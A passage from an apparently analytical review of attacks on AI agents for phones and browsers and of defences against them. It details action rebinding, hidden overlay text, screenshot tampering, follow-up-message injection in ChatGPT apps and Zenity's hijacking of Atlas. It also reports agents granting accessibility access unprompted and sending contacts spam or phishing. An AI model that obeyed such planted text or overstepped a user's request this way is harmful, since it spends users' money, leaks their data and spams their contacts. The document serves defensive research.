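A fingerprint check could distinguish the three cases. W3C lists approving a single payment as a use of WebAuthn. If the user's bank asks for a fingerprint and displays "$3 to the courier", the user can approve the fee in the first case and decide about it in the second. In the third, the user sees $300 and a strange name and can refuse. But the fingerprint shows only that the person was present and agreed to something. What protects the user is seeing the amount and the payee, which must come from the bank and appear where neither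 the agent nor the notes app can change them. If the prompt only asked for a fingerprint to "continue", the user would probably give it in all three cases, because the request would not be surprising during an errand they had started in a shopping app.

A limit set in advance would avoid some of these prompts. With a permission like those in *AC4A*, the user could allow fees of up to $5 to this courier. The first payment would go through and the third would fail, without anyone having to look at the phone. The second would depend on whether the user had thought of fees beforehand. To apply the limit, the system needs a payment request that contains an amount and a recipient, and a tap contains neither.

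### What asking again achieves

Asking for approval returns the decision to a person, who now has information that nobody had when the errand began. In the second case above, the user didn't know about the fee until the agent found it, so even the most careful instruction could have covered it only in general terms.

An approval is weaker evidence of intent if the person didn't read the request. In 2012, Roesner and colleagues cited evidence that users click through prompts, and Meta has given the same warning about agents. The best figure comes from Anthropic's August 2026 study of a coding agent, in which paid testers approved 86.4% of the clearly dangerous commands.

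That figure alone doesn't establish that the cause was approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without looking after many harmless requests, though that is the obvious explanation. Some testers may have read the command and not understood the danger. Paid testers also had less to lose than people spending their own money, and "$300 to a stranger" is much easier to judge than a line of code, so people might do considerably better with payments. The study tested only coding commands, so it doesn't show whether they would.

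It does offer a comparison with automatic screening, which by Anthropic's figures would have blocked 89% of the same commands. If people and software made their mistakes independently, using both would let through

0.864 × 0.11 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5% of the dangerous commands, against 11% with the software alone. On those assumptions, the human adds very little. The assumption of independence may be unfair to people, however, because a user knows things that the software doesn't, such as whether they wanted to pay anybody today. A person's approval is most valuable for requests that look normal to a filter and wrong only to the user.

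This is a reason to ask the user for approval rarely. The parcel errand takes about a dozen rounds of looking and clicking, and if the system asked at every round, the user could easily miss the payment among requests to scroll or open an app. If it asked only before the payment and before sending the message, the user would get two requests and could check each against their own wishes. The user also has to give approval somewhere the agent cannot act. If the question appears in an ordinary window, the agent can press "Confirm" itself, and a hostile page may be able to get it to do so.

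## Whether a hostile app or page can steer the agent

In 2026 several research teams used hostile apps, web pages and browser extensions to try to make agents do things their users had not asked for. All of them succeeded at least some of the time. The evidence is weaker for large companies' products, where the tests are demonstrations with few numbers. The teams that counted trials mostly attacked open-source phone agents.

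### Moving the target

*Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called action rebinding, which doesn't require persuading the model of anything. It exploits the observation-to-action gap, the time between when an agent views the screen and when it clicks, during which the screen can change.

The hostile app has to be on the screen to steer the agent, so the parcel errand as it stands would not expose the user. But suppose the user also wants the delivery time saved in the notes app.

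1. The agent opens the notes app and takes a screenshot, which shows an ordinary "new note" button.
2. The model works out that it should tap this button, which takes several seconds.
3. In the meantime, the notes app tells Android to open a shopping app. Android lets an app do this without any special permission.
4. The agent taps the coordinates it had chosen, where there is now a "buy" button.

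The notes app's developer has found out beforehand, on a similar phone, where the "buy" button appears and how long the agent usually takes. Android delivers a tap to whichever app is at the given coordinates, and the agents in the study did not check which app that was.

Qian and colleagues timed five agents on three tasks, with ten trials of each, and found average gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds. The shortest average is about twenty times the 200-millisecond delay in Roesner and colleagues' button design.

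The team then tried 15 tasks on six open-source Android agents, including sending a text, taking a photo, installing an app and buying something online. Each agent completed at least ten of them. Qian and colleagues report that misdirecting a single tap worked every time on all six agents, but they do not give the number of trials.

In two of the tasks, the misdirected tap granted the hostile app a permission, for the photo album in one and for notifications in the other. Both attacks worked on all six agents, so Android evidently did not block the agents' taps on its permission dialogs. A notes app could therefore get lasting access to the user's photos from an agent that meant to create a note.

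The model's screenshot shows a harmless button, and the model chooses the right action for that screen, but the screenshot is out of date. A filter for suspicious text would not stop this attack because there is no such text to find, and a more careful model would not help because it would be working from the same outdated screenshot.

None of the 67 malware scanners on VirusTotal or the 48 on VirSCAN flagged the app either, because its code only opens other apps. Another tool, MobSF, did rate the app's request to post notifications as dangerous. This somewhat weakens the claim that the attacker needs no dangerous permissions, although only some of the longer attacks depend on notifications.

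### What happens after the first wrong tap

Many harmful actions take more than one tap, and the agent's attempts to recover give the attacker a chance at the next one. After the misdirected tap, the agent takes another screenshot, notices that it is in the wrong app and usually tries to go back. When it returns to the notes app, that app can misdirect another tap by showing its next button in a new place. Three of five agents returned every time. The other two returned in only 45.7% of cases because they preferred the "back" button, which does not always lead to the previous app. To bring them back, the attack posted a notification where the button had been, so that the agent tapped the notification and landed in the hostile app.

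They also found that restricting an agent to certain apps made the attack easier, because the agent treated the unexpected app as an error and relaunched the hostile one directly. They give no rates for this, and their restriction affects what the agent does after it notices the wrong app. This differs from having an ordinary program check which app is in front immediately before each tap. Zhang and colleagues recommend something close to such a check, comparing the app in front before and after each action and keeping a list of the apps a task should involve. Checking just before each tap would not remove the gap, but it should shrink it from seconds to a small fraction of a second.

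When the hostile app opened Android's accessibility settings, agents often went through the remaining steps unprompted and switched on the accessibility service for it, apparently reasoning that the notes app needed it. Android deliberately makes those steps cumbersome. This behavior may matter more than the counted tasks, because with that service the hostile app could act without the agent.

### Confirmation dialogs

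A confirmation prompt such as "Are you sure?" gives the agent a second chance, because it has to look at the screen again before answering. Qian and colleagues tested this with a dialog that asked whether to delete files. In one set of trials, the hostile app's previous screen was unrelated to deletion, and in the other, it gave the agent an innocent-sounding reason to expect the question.

| Agent | Average gap (seconds) | Tasks completed, of 15 | Dialog accepted, unrelated screen | Dialog accepted, prepared screen |
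|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 10.96–15.43 | 15 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Droidrun | 10.95–11.98 | 15 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| mobile-use | 9.90–11.19 | 14 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| AppAgent | Not reported | 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| MobiAgent | 5.50–5.58 | 13 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| AutoGLM | 4.18–5.18 | 13 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Across all six agents, acceptance rose from 1 of 60 trials to 34 of 60, or about 57%, and four of the six still refused at least 40% of the time. The rise from 0% to 100% given in the paper's introduction is true only of AutoGLM.

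The claim that no persuasion is needed doesn't fully hold for the dialog, which works by misleading the model. Qian and colleagues distinguish it from prompt injection because the prepared screen contains no orders. A better model might well refuse more often. The team used Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus where agents allowed a choice of model, and AutoGLM ran on its own small model, so the results are little guide to how the strongest models would respond to the dialog. A better model would make no difference to the single tap unless it were also much faster.

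Speed alone did not protect the agents. AutoGLM had the shortest gaps and gave in to every prepared dialog.

The researchers also used only one type of phone unless they state otherwise, and for the longer attacks they chose target apps that keep their state in the background. On that phone, a notification covered the "delete" button and spoiled the file-deletion attack on two agents. An attacker would have to allow for many combinations of phone, app version and agent, and somebody watching the phone would see the wrong app appear. Qian and colleagues suggest that the hostile app could wait until the phone lies still and the taps look mechanical, but they report no test of this.

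### Text that only the model reads

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested the other approach, in which the attacker changes what the model reads. They tried seven attacks on five open-source agents that control a phone from a PC, with 20 trials per attack. Each agent was vulnerable to at least six of the attacks.

In the simplest attack, a hostile app lays almost transparent text over the screen. At 2% opacity, which Zhang and colleagues put below what people normally notice, six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read the text in at least 18 of 20 trials. The text was a neutral sentence, so the test did not measure whether the models would obey hidden instructions. The researchers deliberately did not try to make an instruction persuasive. The results show that an attacker can deliver hidden text to the model, and the chance of success after that depends on how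 well the model resists prompt injection.

Another attack places text where a modern phone's rounded corners or camera cut-out hide it from the user. A screenshot is a full rectangle, so the agent still receives the text. On a Pixel 4, the hidden strip at one corner is about 78 pixels wide, enough for a short command. All five agents read text placed there. Agents could mask the corners, but the researchers regard this as a workaround.

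The third attack on what the agent sees is a fake login page that covers WeChat as it opens. According to The Hacker News, all five agents typed in the password, which the user had included in the instruction, in all 100 trials, where a person might have hesitated. However, the hostile app uses the accessibility service to notice when WeChat opens, and any app with that service is already dangerous.

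The remaining attacks exploit the way these tools are built:

- Four of the five agents save each screenshot as a file before sending it to the PC. A hostile app has between 50 and 500 milliseconds to alter the file, and it succeeded in 19 or 20 of 20 trials. MobA sends the picture straight to the PC and largely avoids the problem.
- Three agents type some or all text by broadcasting it inside the phone, where any app can listen without a permission. With MobA, one accented letter is enough to broadcast the whole message, so a text to a friend called Zoë would be public to every app that listened for it.
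- An app that declares itself an accessibility service can read whatever any of the five types, including passwords.
- On four agents, text that the model reads off the phone and types can end up running as a command on the PC.

In one run against AppAgent, the team combined hidden text, an altered screenshot and this last flaw to run a command on the computer from an app on the phone. The app needed only permission to draw over other apps and to use shared storage. Android's sandbox worked as designed throughout, since the app never accessed the PC itself and the agent passed the command along.

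Most of these construction flaws have ordinary fixes, and two of the projects already use one of those fixes each. The Hacker News checked the code on 17 July and found the weaknesses still there. Zidong Zhang, the first author, said the maintainers had not answered the team's emails.

Open-AutoGLM asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, but the model decides which actions are sensitive. An attacker who controls what the model sees can therefore influence whether the confirmation request appears.

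### One app steering another through a shared conversation

Hostile text can reach an agent by routes other than the screen. Wang and colleagues studied third-party apps in ChatGPT, whose number grew from 122 in December 2025 to 888 in May 2026. These apps can send the model follow-up messages, such as a request to summarise results. A message stays in the conversation, and the model may act on it much later, when the user has moved to another app.

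Their demonstration used two apps they wrote themselves. When a user asked a sightseeing app about Tokyo, the app answered properly but also gave the model a false correction about the destination. When the user later asked for hotels, the model had the hotel app search in Osaka. The user would probably blame the hotel app, which did nothing wrong, or assume that ChatGPT had made the mistake on its own. In a second version, the model called the hotel app immediately, although the user had not asked about hotels.

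Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models the team tested, though one model needed different wording. The team ran several sessions per model but published only whether the attacks worked, not how often, so they may have worked only occasionally or every time. The hotel app had a single function, and a real attacker would first have to get an app through OpenAI's review. Wang and colleagues doubt that review would help much, because an app can fetch the text of its messages from its own server after approval. None of the variants they tried worked on GPT-5.5 Thinking when the instructions arrived in the structured data that a tool returned.

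The messaging function also has two undocumented options. One gives a message the same rank as the platform's own instructions, above the user's, and the other hides the message from the user. No outside developer was using either option in the 806 app components analysed. The basic attack works without these options.

Wang and colleagues reported this to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI said it fell outside its reward programme for security flaws, under which prompt injection counted as a model behaviour issue, and the options still worked in May. Removing them would be easy, but the shared conversation is harder to give up because it lets a user say "add that flight to my calendar" and have the model combine two apps.

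An agent that reads several apps' windows can be tricked in the same way if it has no source labels. A source label is a record, kept outside the model, of which app or web page supplied a piece of content.

### Web pages and browser agents

Zenity attacked agents that many people could install. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, it presented more than 20 security issues in AI browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Most attention went to OpenAI's Atlas, which Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas* calls the most hardened agentic browser the firm had tested. Atlas had no access to local files, refused to open some pages and asked for confirmation before sensitive actions.

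In the WhatsApp test, the researchers planted a comment under a popular post on X and asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link there. The linked page contained hidden instructions. Atlas opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was already logged in, and sent every contact the same invitation to sign up for the newsletter. A recipient who passed the invitation to their own agent could have spread it further.

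Gulf News reports that researchers got past the protections in OpenAI's Atlas browser by mixing their own instructions with the user's genuine request, a technique they call intent collision, and telling the agent that it was working in a test environment with fake WhatsApp users. The newspaper also reports that Atlas's filters only caught threats in English. The agent could not have checked the story about the test environment from inside the browser, but a limit on how many people it may message per task would have applied whether or not the agent accepted the story.

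Accounts of the second test differ. According to Gulf News, Atlas added a delivery address to a signed-in Amazon account and put a tablet in the cart, and OpenAI's safeguards then stopped it from paying. The researchers had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did. In SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, the agent ordered something cheap and persuaded Rufus to swap it for an Xbox. In both versions, OpenAI's safeguards did not cover what another company's agent would do on request.

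Zenity had reported the issue to OpenAI in January. *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who called prompt injection an area of active research and said, "Earlier this year, we deployed an update to address the issue." The same protections extend to browsing in the new ChatGPT app. OpenAI had already decided to discontinue Atlas on 9 August, four days after the presentation, so the demonstrations were of a now-discontinued product as it was before the update. It is unclear whether they would still work on its successor.

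SC Media reports that a malicious calendar invitation let researchers take over a PC through Perplexity's Comet in about five seconds. Perplexity has fixed the flaw. Anthropic's Claude extension sent phishing emails without the user's knowledge. It also waited for one-time codes to arrive by email and used them to get into accounts protected by a second login step.

Google's Gemini in Chrome deleted a user's cloud servers, but the researchers could not get it to touch local files and had trouble sending it to a malicious address. Google was the only one of the five companies to fix every reported flaw. The others said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or did not consider them worth fixing.

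Zenity sells AI security, and the published accounts describe the attacks that worked without giving the number of attempts that failed first. They are good evidence that the products could be hijacked, but we can't reliably infer from them how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. They add to the open-source studies by showing that researchers got past real companies' safeguards, including filters and confirmation steps.

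Another browser attack also worked without persuading the agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the security firm Manifold found a way for one browser extension to start tasks in another, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Claude's extension waited for the user to click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but did not check that the click was genuine. A few lines of code in the other extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had switched on the "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently. Browsers mark clicks that scripts produce, so checking for that mark would apparently have helped.

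### What a developer's hijack rate covers

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, while a hijack rate measures how often it does. Developers are in the best position to measure this rate because they can run thousands of trials with their safeguards on. The lowest rate so far comes from Trajectory Labs' tests of Claude in auto mode, in which no attempt succeeded.

That result is compatible with Zenity's. Trajectory Labs tested a coding agent, while Zenity tested browsers logged in to personal accounts, where almost every page contains text from strangers. Zenity's researchers also presumably reworked their text until it succeeded, as real attackers would, and reported that version.

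Small rates still matter when one hostile page reaches many agents. The Trajectory Labs result still leaves room for a true rate of about 0.4%. If a planted comment on X came before 1,000 agents and each had that chance of obeying it, the attacker could expect

1,000 × 0.004 = 4

hijacks, and each one could message all of a user's contacts. This is an upper estimate carried over from a different product, so it is no forecast for browsers. It does explain why a low rate reassures one careful user more than it reassures the company that serves a million of them.

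More importantly, such rates count only the cases in which the model obeys someone else's text. They would leave out action rebinding, because the model never obeys the attacker, and the forged click in Claude for Chrome, because the extension treated it as the user's. A developer could therefore report no successful injections and still ship an agent whose taps a hostile app can redirect. Measuring that would require changing the screen while the model is thinking and counting the taps that land in an app that was not in the screenshot.

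### Attacks outside the laboratory

Zhang told The Hacker News that his team had no evidence of anyone using its techniques outside a controlled setting. Qian, Wang and their colleagues used their own devices, apps or accounts. The Black Hat demonstrations were also the researchers' work, not reports of real victims.

The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence of safety. The phone attacks need a hostile app, an agent in the middle of a task and, for the July tests, a phone with debugging switched on. Few people meet all those conditions, so attackers have had little to gain. Use of AI browsers is also modest, according to Gulf News, partly because the agents are slow. If people start using agents more, attackers will have more to gain even if the technology stays the same.

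Some attacks would also be hard to recognise afterwards. A purchase made by a redirected tap appears in the shop's records as the customer's own order. A customer who notices it may suspect a child, a stolen card or a mistake by the agent, and a scan of the phone would find no malware. Hotel results for the wrong city would look like an ordinary error.

### Products and prototypes

| Study | What the researchers attacked | In public use as a finished product? | What the attacker needs | What the results measure |
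|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Six Android agents | No, open-source tools | An installed app that the user asks the agent to open | Success by task, with trial counts for dialogs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five Android agents run from a PC | No, open-source tools | An installed app, usually with one or two permissions | Success in 20 trials per attack |
| Wang and colleagues | Apps inside ChatGPT | Yes | An app that the user has connected | Pass marks for six models |
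| Zenity | Browser agents from five companies | Yes, though Atlas has since closed | A post, page, email or calendar invitation | Demonstrations without rates |
| Manifold | Claude for Chrome | Yes | Another installed browser extension | One demonstrated flaw |

The open-source tools are fairly well known. Open-AutoGLM alone has more than 25,000 stars on GitHub, and its instructions include steps for enabling the debugging access that the July attacks rely on. But a programmer who installs such a tool has accepted a kind of risk that someone who buys a phone with a built-in assistant has not.

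None of these studies tested a phone maker's own assistant. Zhang and colleagues excluded Samsung's Bixby, Xiaomi's XiaoAi and all iPhone agents because those have different privileges. Many of their attacks would not work unchanged on a built-in assistant, which doesn't need to send screenshots through a shared folder, type through a debugging tool or rely on a PC.

Hidden text and action rebinding are more likely to carry over. Any agent that reads the screen may read text the user cannot see, unless its maker removes that text first. Qian and colleagues argue that every such agent also has a gap between screenshot and tap, whether it taps through the debugging interface or Android's own input service, because the model always takes time to choose an action. Their argument is convincing about the gap, but it does not show that the attack would succeed, because a phone's maker controls the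 operating system and could cancel any tap if the app in front has changed since the screenshot.

Android's Computer Control may already block a switch to an app outside its six-app session, but Qian and colleagues did not test it. In the errand with the added note, the notes, shopping and text-message apps would all be on the approved list. Unless Android also checks which of them is in front at the moment of the tap, the hostile app could bring up one of the others and make the agent press "buy" or "send".

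## Whether an action can be tied to the source that prompted it

In the confused deputy view, the root problem is that an agent's tap does not show whose request led to it. Some researchers try to connect actions to their sources with source labels, which record where each piece of content came from. Others keep strangers' text away from the part of the agent that chooses actions, or compare each action with what the user asked for.

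Ahn and Lee, whose Android study appeared in October 2026, express the requirement as a rule for any action *a*:

Allow(*a*) = SourceEligible(*a*) ∧ TaskAuthorized(*a*).

The data in the action must come from an approved source, and the user must have authorized the action, including its recipient. In the parcel errand, texting the delivery time to a stranger would fail the authorization test, even though the time came from the shopping app. If the agent instead texted the friend a payment link from the notes app, it would fail the source test, although the user asked for a message to that friend. Surapani and colleagues similarly want every tool call checked against two records, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where the content behind the call came from.

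### Web text without an origin

To apply the source test inside a browser, an agent's maker needs the origin of each piece of text, which is the protocol, host and port that browsers use to keep sites apart. Ahn and Lee found that accessibility data identifies only the app showing a page. The data does mark embedded pages as frames, so an agent could refuse everything in them, but it could not accept one site's frame and refuse another's.

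The researchers got the same result with an ordinary accessibility service, with a modified version of Android, and with an unmodified copy of WebView, the component that displays web pages inside apps. But they recorded only the first 80 characters of each value and tested only two versions of WebView, so they do not claim that accessibility data could never reveal an origin. The vendor had not confirmed the gap as a vulnerability.

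### Refusing to act after untrusted reading

Android records which app supplied a piece of accessibility data, and Ahn and Lee built a monitor that uses this record. The monitor covers agents that act by calling functions in other apps.

1. Android logs which apps supplied the text that the agent reads.
2. When the agent calls a function that changes something, such as sending a message, Android looks up the apps from the last 60 seconds, leaving out the agent itself and the app it is calling.
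3. If all of them are on a trusted list, the call goes through.
4. If any is not, Android withholds the call unless the user has confirmed it on a trusted prompt.

The researchers planted text meant to redirect a message to an attacker and gave the task to two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini. The models chose the attacker's target in all 19 recorded trials, and the monitor stopped every message. It also stopped all 20 harmless messages that the test program submitted after the agent had read the same untrusted content. In a separate probe, it stopped a task that had used nothing untrusted, because an app from the previous task was still within the 60 seconds. Harmless messages went through in another set of trials, but the test program had marked them as confirmed in advance.

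Hostile text cannot get past the monitor by claiming to be trusted. When planted text claimed to be "user-authorized, trusted first-party" content, Qwen2.5-7B obeyed it in all 10 trials, but the monitor blocked all 10 messages. Labels that only the model sees were less effective. They protected Qwen2.5-7B from a blunt attack, but reworded attacks succeeded in 10, 10, 3 and 5 of 10 trials.

The larger models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5, never chose the attacker's target in 49 to 59 trials per model. Those trials were exploratory, and zero in 59 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, so it's unclear whether a stronger model needs the monitor.

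For the parcel errand, somebody would have to decide whether to put the shopping app on the trusted list. If it isn't on the list, the agent can't text the friend the delivery time unless the user confirms. If it is, the monitor lets through a seller's product description as well as the delivery time, because it doesn't distinguish between authors within an app. The monitor doesn't count a fraudster's text message against the agent's call to send a text, because both messages go through the same app.

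### Why labels spread

Many ordinary requests depend on text that the user did not write. Ahn and Lee examined the correct solutions in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and office tasks. Of the 81 sensitive values in those solutions, such as recipients and amounts, 44 appeared in the emails, calendars and documents but not in the user's request. With a narrower definition of "sensitive", the count was 25 of 57. One request referred to the participants of an earlier meeting, whose names were in the calendar. A rule that accepted only values the user had typed would have blocked that task.

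A more precise system would label each value instead of each minute of reading. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies the model as the obstacle. When a model has read text from several sources, nobody can currently tell which of them shaped its answer, so to be safe the system should give the answer all their labels. After a few rounds, every value carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. Researchers call this label explosion.

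The paper proposes measuring influence, for example by removing one source and checking whether the agent's action changes. It also discusses endorsement, an exception Rajani and colleagues use to let code accept outside influence on purpose. Someone still has to decide when to grant that exception, which the paper calls a longstanding challenge.

### Keeping the label attached to the text

Ahn and Lee's other prototype handles a case where the user wants to share one exact passage from a web page with one person. It avoids label explosion by giving the agent a reference to the passage, so the model never has to reproduce the words.

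1. A modified browser attaches an origin, a document number and a digest (a short fingerprint of the text) to each passage.
2. The user selects a passage and approves the recipient.
3. Android stores a copy of the passage with its origin and gives the agent only an opaque reference to it.
4. The agent calls the messaging app's function with that reference.
5. Android and the messaging app check the passage, the recipient and the origin against the approval, which works only once.

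The reference works much like a capability, but it also restricts where the text can come from. In one test, identical text appeared on an approved site and an unapproved one. The prototype sent both with the origin check off, but only the text from the approved site with it on. A rule that trusted the whole browser app would have accepted both, and one that blocked all embedded web content would have rejected both. If the page changed after the selection, the messaging app still sent the stored copy.

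This is evidence that the check can work, but weak evidence that it stops attacks. The researchers mostly called the functions themselves, once per condition, and a test program stood in for the user's approval. They ran a live agent 24 times with hostile text on the page, but it never chose the unapproved passage, so the check was never tested against a misled model. The agent's instructions also included labels identifying the approved passage, which an agent reading through Android's real accessibility interface would not have.

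Ahn and Lee list what a trustworthy version would still need:

- The browser has to capture the text and its origin at the same instant, or the page could change in between.
- Android has to verify that the origin comes from a real browser, because another app could forge it.
- The approval has to cover the exact bytes sent, and the prompt has to flag look-alike characters.
- The approval has to name the actual phone number or address, not only a display name.
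- The receiving service needs the approval's one-time code, so that a repeated request does not act twice.

The design also covers only exact copies. If the agent turns "Delivery window 14:00–16:00" into "My parcel comes after two", the reference no longer applies, and the user would have to approve the new sentence. An approved origin doesn't make the text trustworthy, because a shop's order page and a stranger's product review can share the same origin.

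### Planning before looking

A different solution is to have the agent choose its actions before it sees any untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea from CaMeL, a design for agents that call named functions. In its version, one model plans and another looks at the screen.

1. The planning model reads the user's request but never the screen. It writes a complete program, with branches for the situations that might arise.
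2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program.
3. When the program needs a fact, such as the position of a button, a separate vision model examines the screen and returns it.
4. A further model call tests conditions such as "is this the login page?", and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

If the hostile notes app tells the agent to copy a login code, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the vision model cannot add one. This guarantee holds even if no model recognises the attack, but it requires a great deal of preparation. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks, where the agent calls named functions. Roughly half of each program consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

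An attacker can still influence which branch runs and where a click lands. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the vision model found the fake one and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. In another, they altered an advertisement's pixels so the vision model returned the wrong coordinates with a plausible explanation.

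Both attacks got past two defences: comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure, and asking a second model to check the first one's answer. The structure check did stop the fake cookie notice in one type of advertisement. On a phone, a hostile app could presumably imitate whatever pop-up the agent expects to dismiss. Action rebinding could still work too, since the screen can change after the vision model has found a button.

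#### The loss in task success

Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. They measured this on the 109 tasks in a standard desktop benchmark that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the protected agent solved 31 of the 109 tasks (28%). Using five attempts in practice would require a way to recognise the successful one, and could repeat actions such as sending a text message.

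The paper also reports a 19% improvement for UITars, a smaller open model. In that comparison, the protected agent had three attempts per task and the unprotected agent apparently had one. With the same number of attempts, the protected agent solved 51 of 339 tasks and the unprotected agent solved 60.

These numbers may understate what is possible now, because the choice of planning model affected the results a lot and all nine planners compared date from 2025 or earlier. Swapping the model that operated the computer changed the results very little. But even a better planner cannot foresee everything. A request such as "reply to whatever my landlord asks" depends on a message that the planner is not allowed to read.

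### Limiting the sites an agent can use

Google's Chrome browser is less strict, letting the planning model see web pages but restricting which ones. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes this design, called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, the browser keeps one set of origins that the agent may read and another in which it may also click and type. A separate function that doesn't see untrusted page content decides whether a site is relevant. Chrome can also remove embedded frames that come from unapproved origins before the model sees the page. This would have removed the fake cookie notice if the advertisement containing it had come from such an origin.

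An agent filling a shopping basket with ingredients from a recipe could thus read the recipe site and act on the shop's site, but do nothing on the user's bank site. This restriction restores part of the same-origin policy, but it does not show which text led to a click. A hostile comment on the recipe site could still lead the agent to add the wrong item to the basket, because both sites belong to the task.

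Chrome also checks for this with the User Alignment Critic, a second model that vetoes proposed actions that do not serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of each action but not the page's text, so a hostile page's text cannot influence it directly. It may still miss a bad action that looks relevant. For example, it would probably accept an unneeded ingredient.

Parker also writes that the first version tracked only the origins where the agent may act, so it lacked the separate limit on reading. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports a successful theft of data across sites in ChatGPT Atlas. Its researchers also observed the preconditions for such a theft in Chrome with Gemini, if a prompt injection succeeded, but this is weaker evidence than a completed theft.

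### Working out what a click does

A tap contains no recipient or amount for a program to check. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system that tries to translate taps into functions. Developers prepare policies for each app with the help of a language model, and each policy applies to one function under one user intention. For example, deleting a file the user named requires that the request mention the file, while deleting duplicates requires a recent backup.

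1. A language model reads the user's request, without any screen content, and picks the matching intentions.
2. The agent proposes a tap at given coordinates.
3. CSAgent looks up the interface element at those coordinates in the tree of buttons and labels that Android supplies.
4. It matches the element to a function, such as "send", and applies the policy for the user's intention.
5. If a rule fails, it asks the user or lets the agent try something else.

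CSAgent checks whether the user's request justifies the tap, which covers the authorization half of Ahn and Lee's rule, but it keeps no general record of which text prompted the tap. The check could also stop some redirected taps, because a "buy" button that had replaced "new note" would match a different function. Gong and colleagues did not test this, and they assume the apps are trustworthy, but the notes app is not.

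CSAgent's developers claim it blocks more than 99.36% of attacks. They calculated this from the geometric mean of attack success rates on three benchmarks: 1.97% on AgentDojo, 1.21% on a set of Android tasks and 0.11% on command-line tasks. The ordinary average is 1.1%, which is still low. But for the Android test, the team paired user requests with actions that did not fit them and counted how many CSAgent let through, rather than running live attacks. The policies came from an analysis of each app's source code, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial apps.

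The protection also made the agent less useful. In AgentDojo's tests under attack, the unprotected agent completed 53.75% of its original tasks and the protected one completed 35.48%. Gong and colleagues attribute most of this drop to tasks that depend on email and web pages, which they had classified as untrusted. Their evaluation ended a task at the first refusal, so the drop would be smaller if users could approve refused actions.

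### Named calls and the identity they carry

Developers can also make the translation unnecessary by publishing functions for agents to call. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* compares these functions to the tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol.

According to Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager*, an app needs a special permission to call another app's functions. Once it has the permission, Android by default lets it "always" call the functions of any app whose developer has not adopted the newer user controls. The user can restrict this in the settings, and Google plans to remove this default in a future release.

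Android can identify the calling agent to the receiving app, but MingWei's *Update documentation to discourage the usage of calling package info* changed Android's documentation to steer developers away from relying on this information. The description of the change gives no reason. The agent's identity also doesn't show where the values in the call came from. In one example from Android Developers, a user asks an agent to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The shopping-list app receives the call from the agent, but the ingredients come from Lisa, or from somebody who has taken over her account.

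A source label would not help much if the agent filled it in itself. In one configuration of Ahn and Lee's monitor, the caller supplied the list of sources, and they acknowledge that a caller could alter it. Their stricter configuration ignored the caller's list and used Android's own log.

Apple's counterpart is App Intents, a framework in which developers declare actions that Siri and the Shortcuts app can run. Gong and colleagues count it among the interfaces that let agents act without clicking. The call reaches the app through Apple's software, so the app can rely on the system to deliver it. But as on Android, a stranger may still have chosen the values passed to a named action, even if they are well formed.

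### Agents that see only pixels

Many cross-app agents work from screenshots, which contain no source labels. Several of these defences could still work if the operating system or browser kept track of where the on-screen content came from and gave that information to a checker outside the model.

| Approach | What the checker needs | When the agent has only a screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Lee's app monitor | The apps whose text the agent read | The accessibility log is empty, so the prototype withholds every unconfirmed change |
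| Ahn and Lee's origin check | The selected text and its web origin | Fails unless the browser supplies both separately |
| Foerster and colleagues' planning | The user's request | Works, but fake buttons can steer it |
| Agent Origin Sets | The origin of each frame | Works if Chrome prepares the picture, fails if the agent captures the whole desktop |
| CSAgent | The interface element under the tap | Works if the system supplies the interface tree and the app has policies |
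| AppFunctions and App Intents | A published function | The call works, but values copied from the picture have no source |

Of the approaches here, only planning before looking has a working version for screenshots and needs no cooperation from the apps, but with a single attempt it fails at most of the tasks that a strong agent could otherwise do. The others depend on structure that somebody has to provide. For example, CSAgent may have nothing to look up in an app that draws its buttons as one picture, as many games do.

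An operating system could label the regions of a screenshot by app, because it arranges the windows and tracks which app drew each one. The labels would distinguish the notes app's notification from the text-message app beneath it, but the friend's question and a fraudster's link in the same conversation list would both carry the text-message app's label.

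## Whether a separate account or virtual machine restores the boundary

An agent's maker can also limit what the agent can reach, accepting that someone may steer it. Some people see an agent as a second user of the machine and want it to have its own account. Others put the agent in a virtual machine or on a computer in a datacenter. In each case, the protection depends on which files and logins the user gives the agent.

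### Agent accounts on Windows

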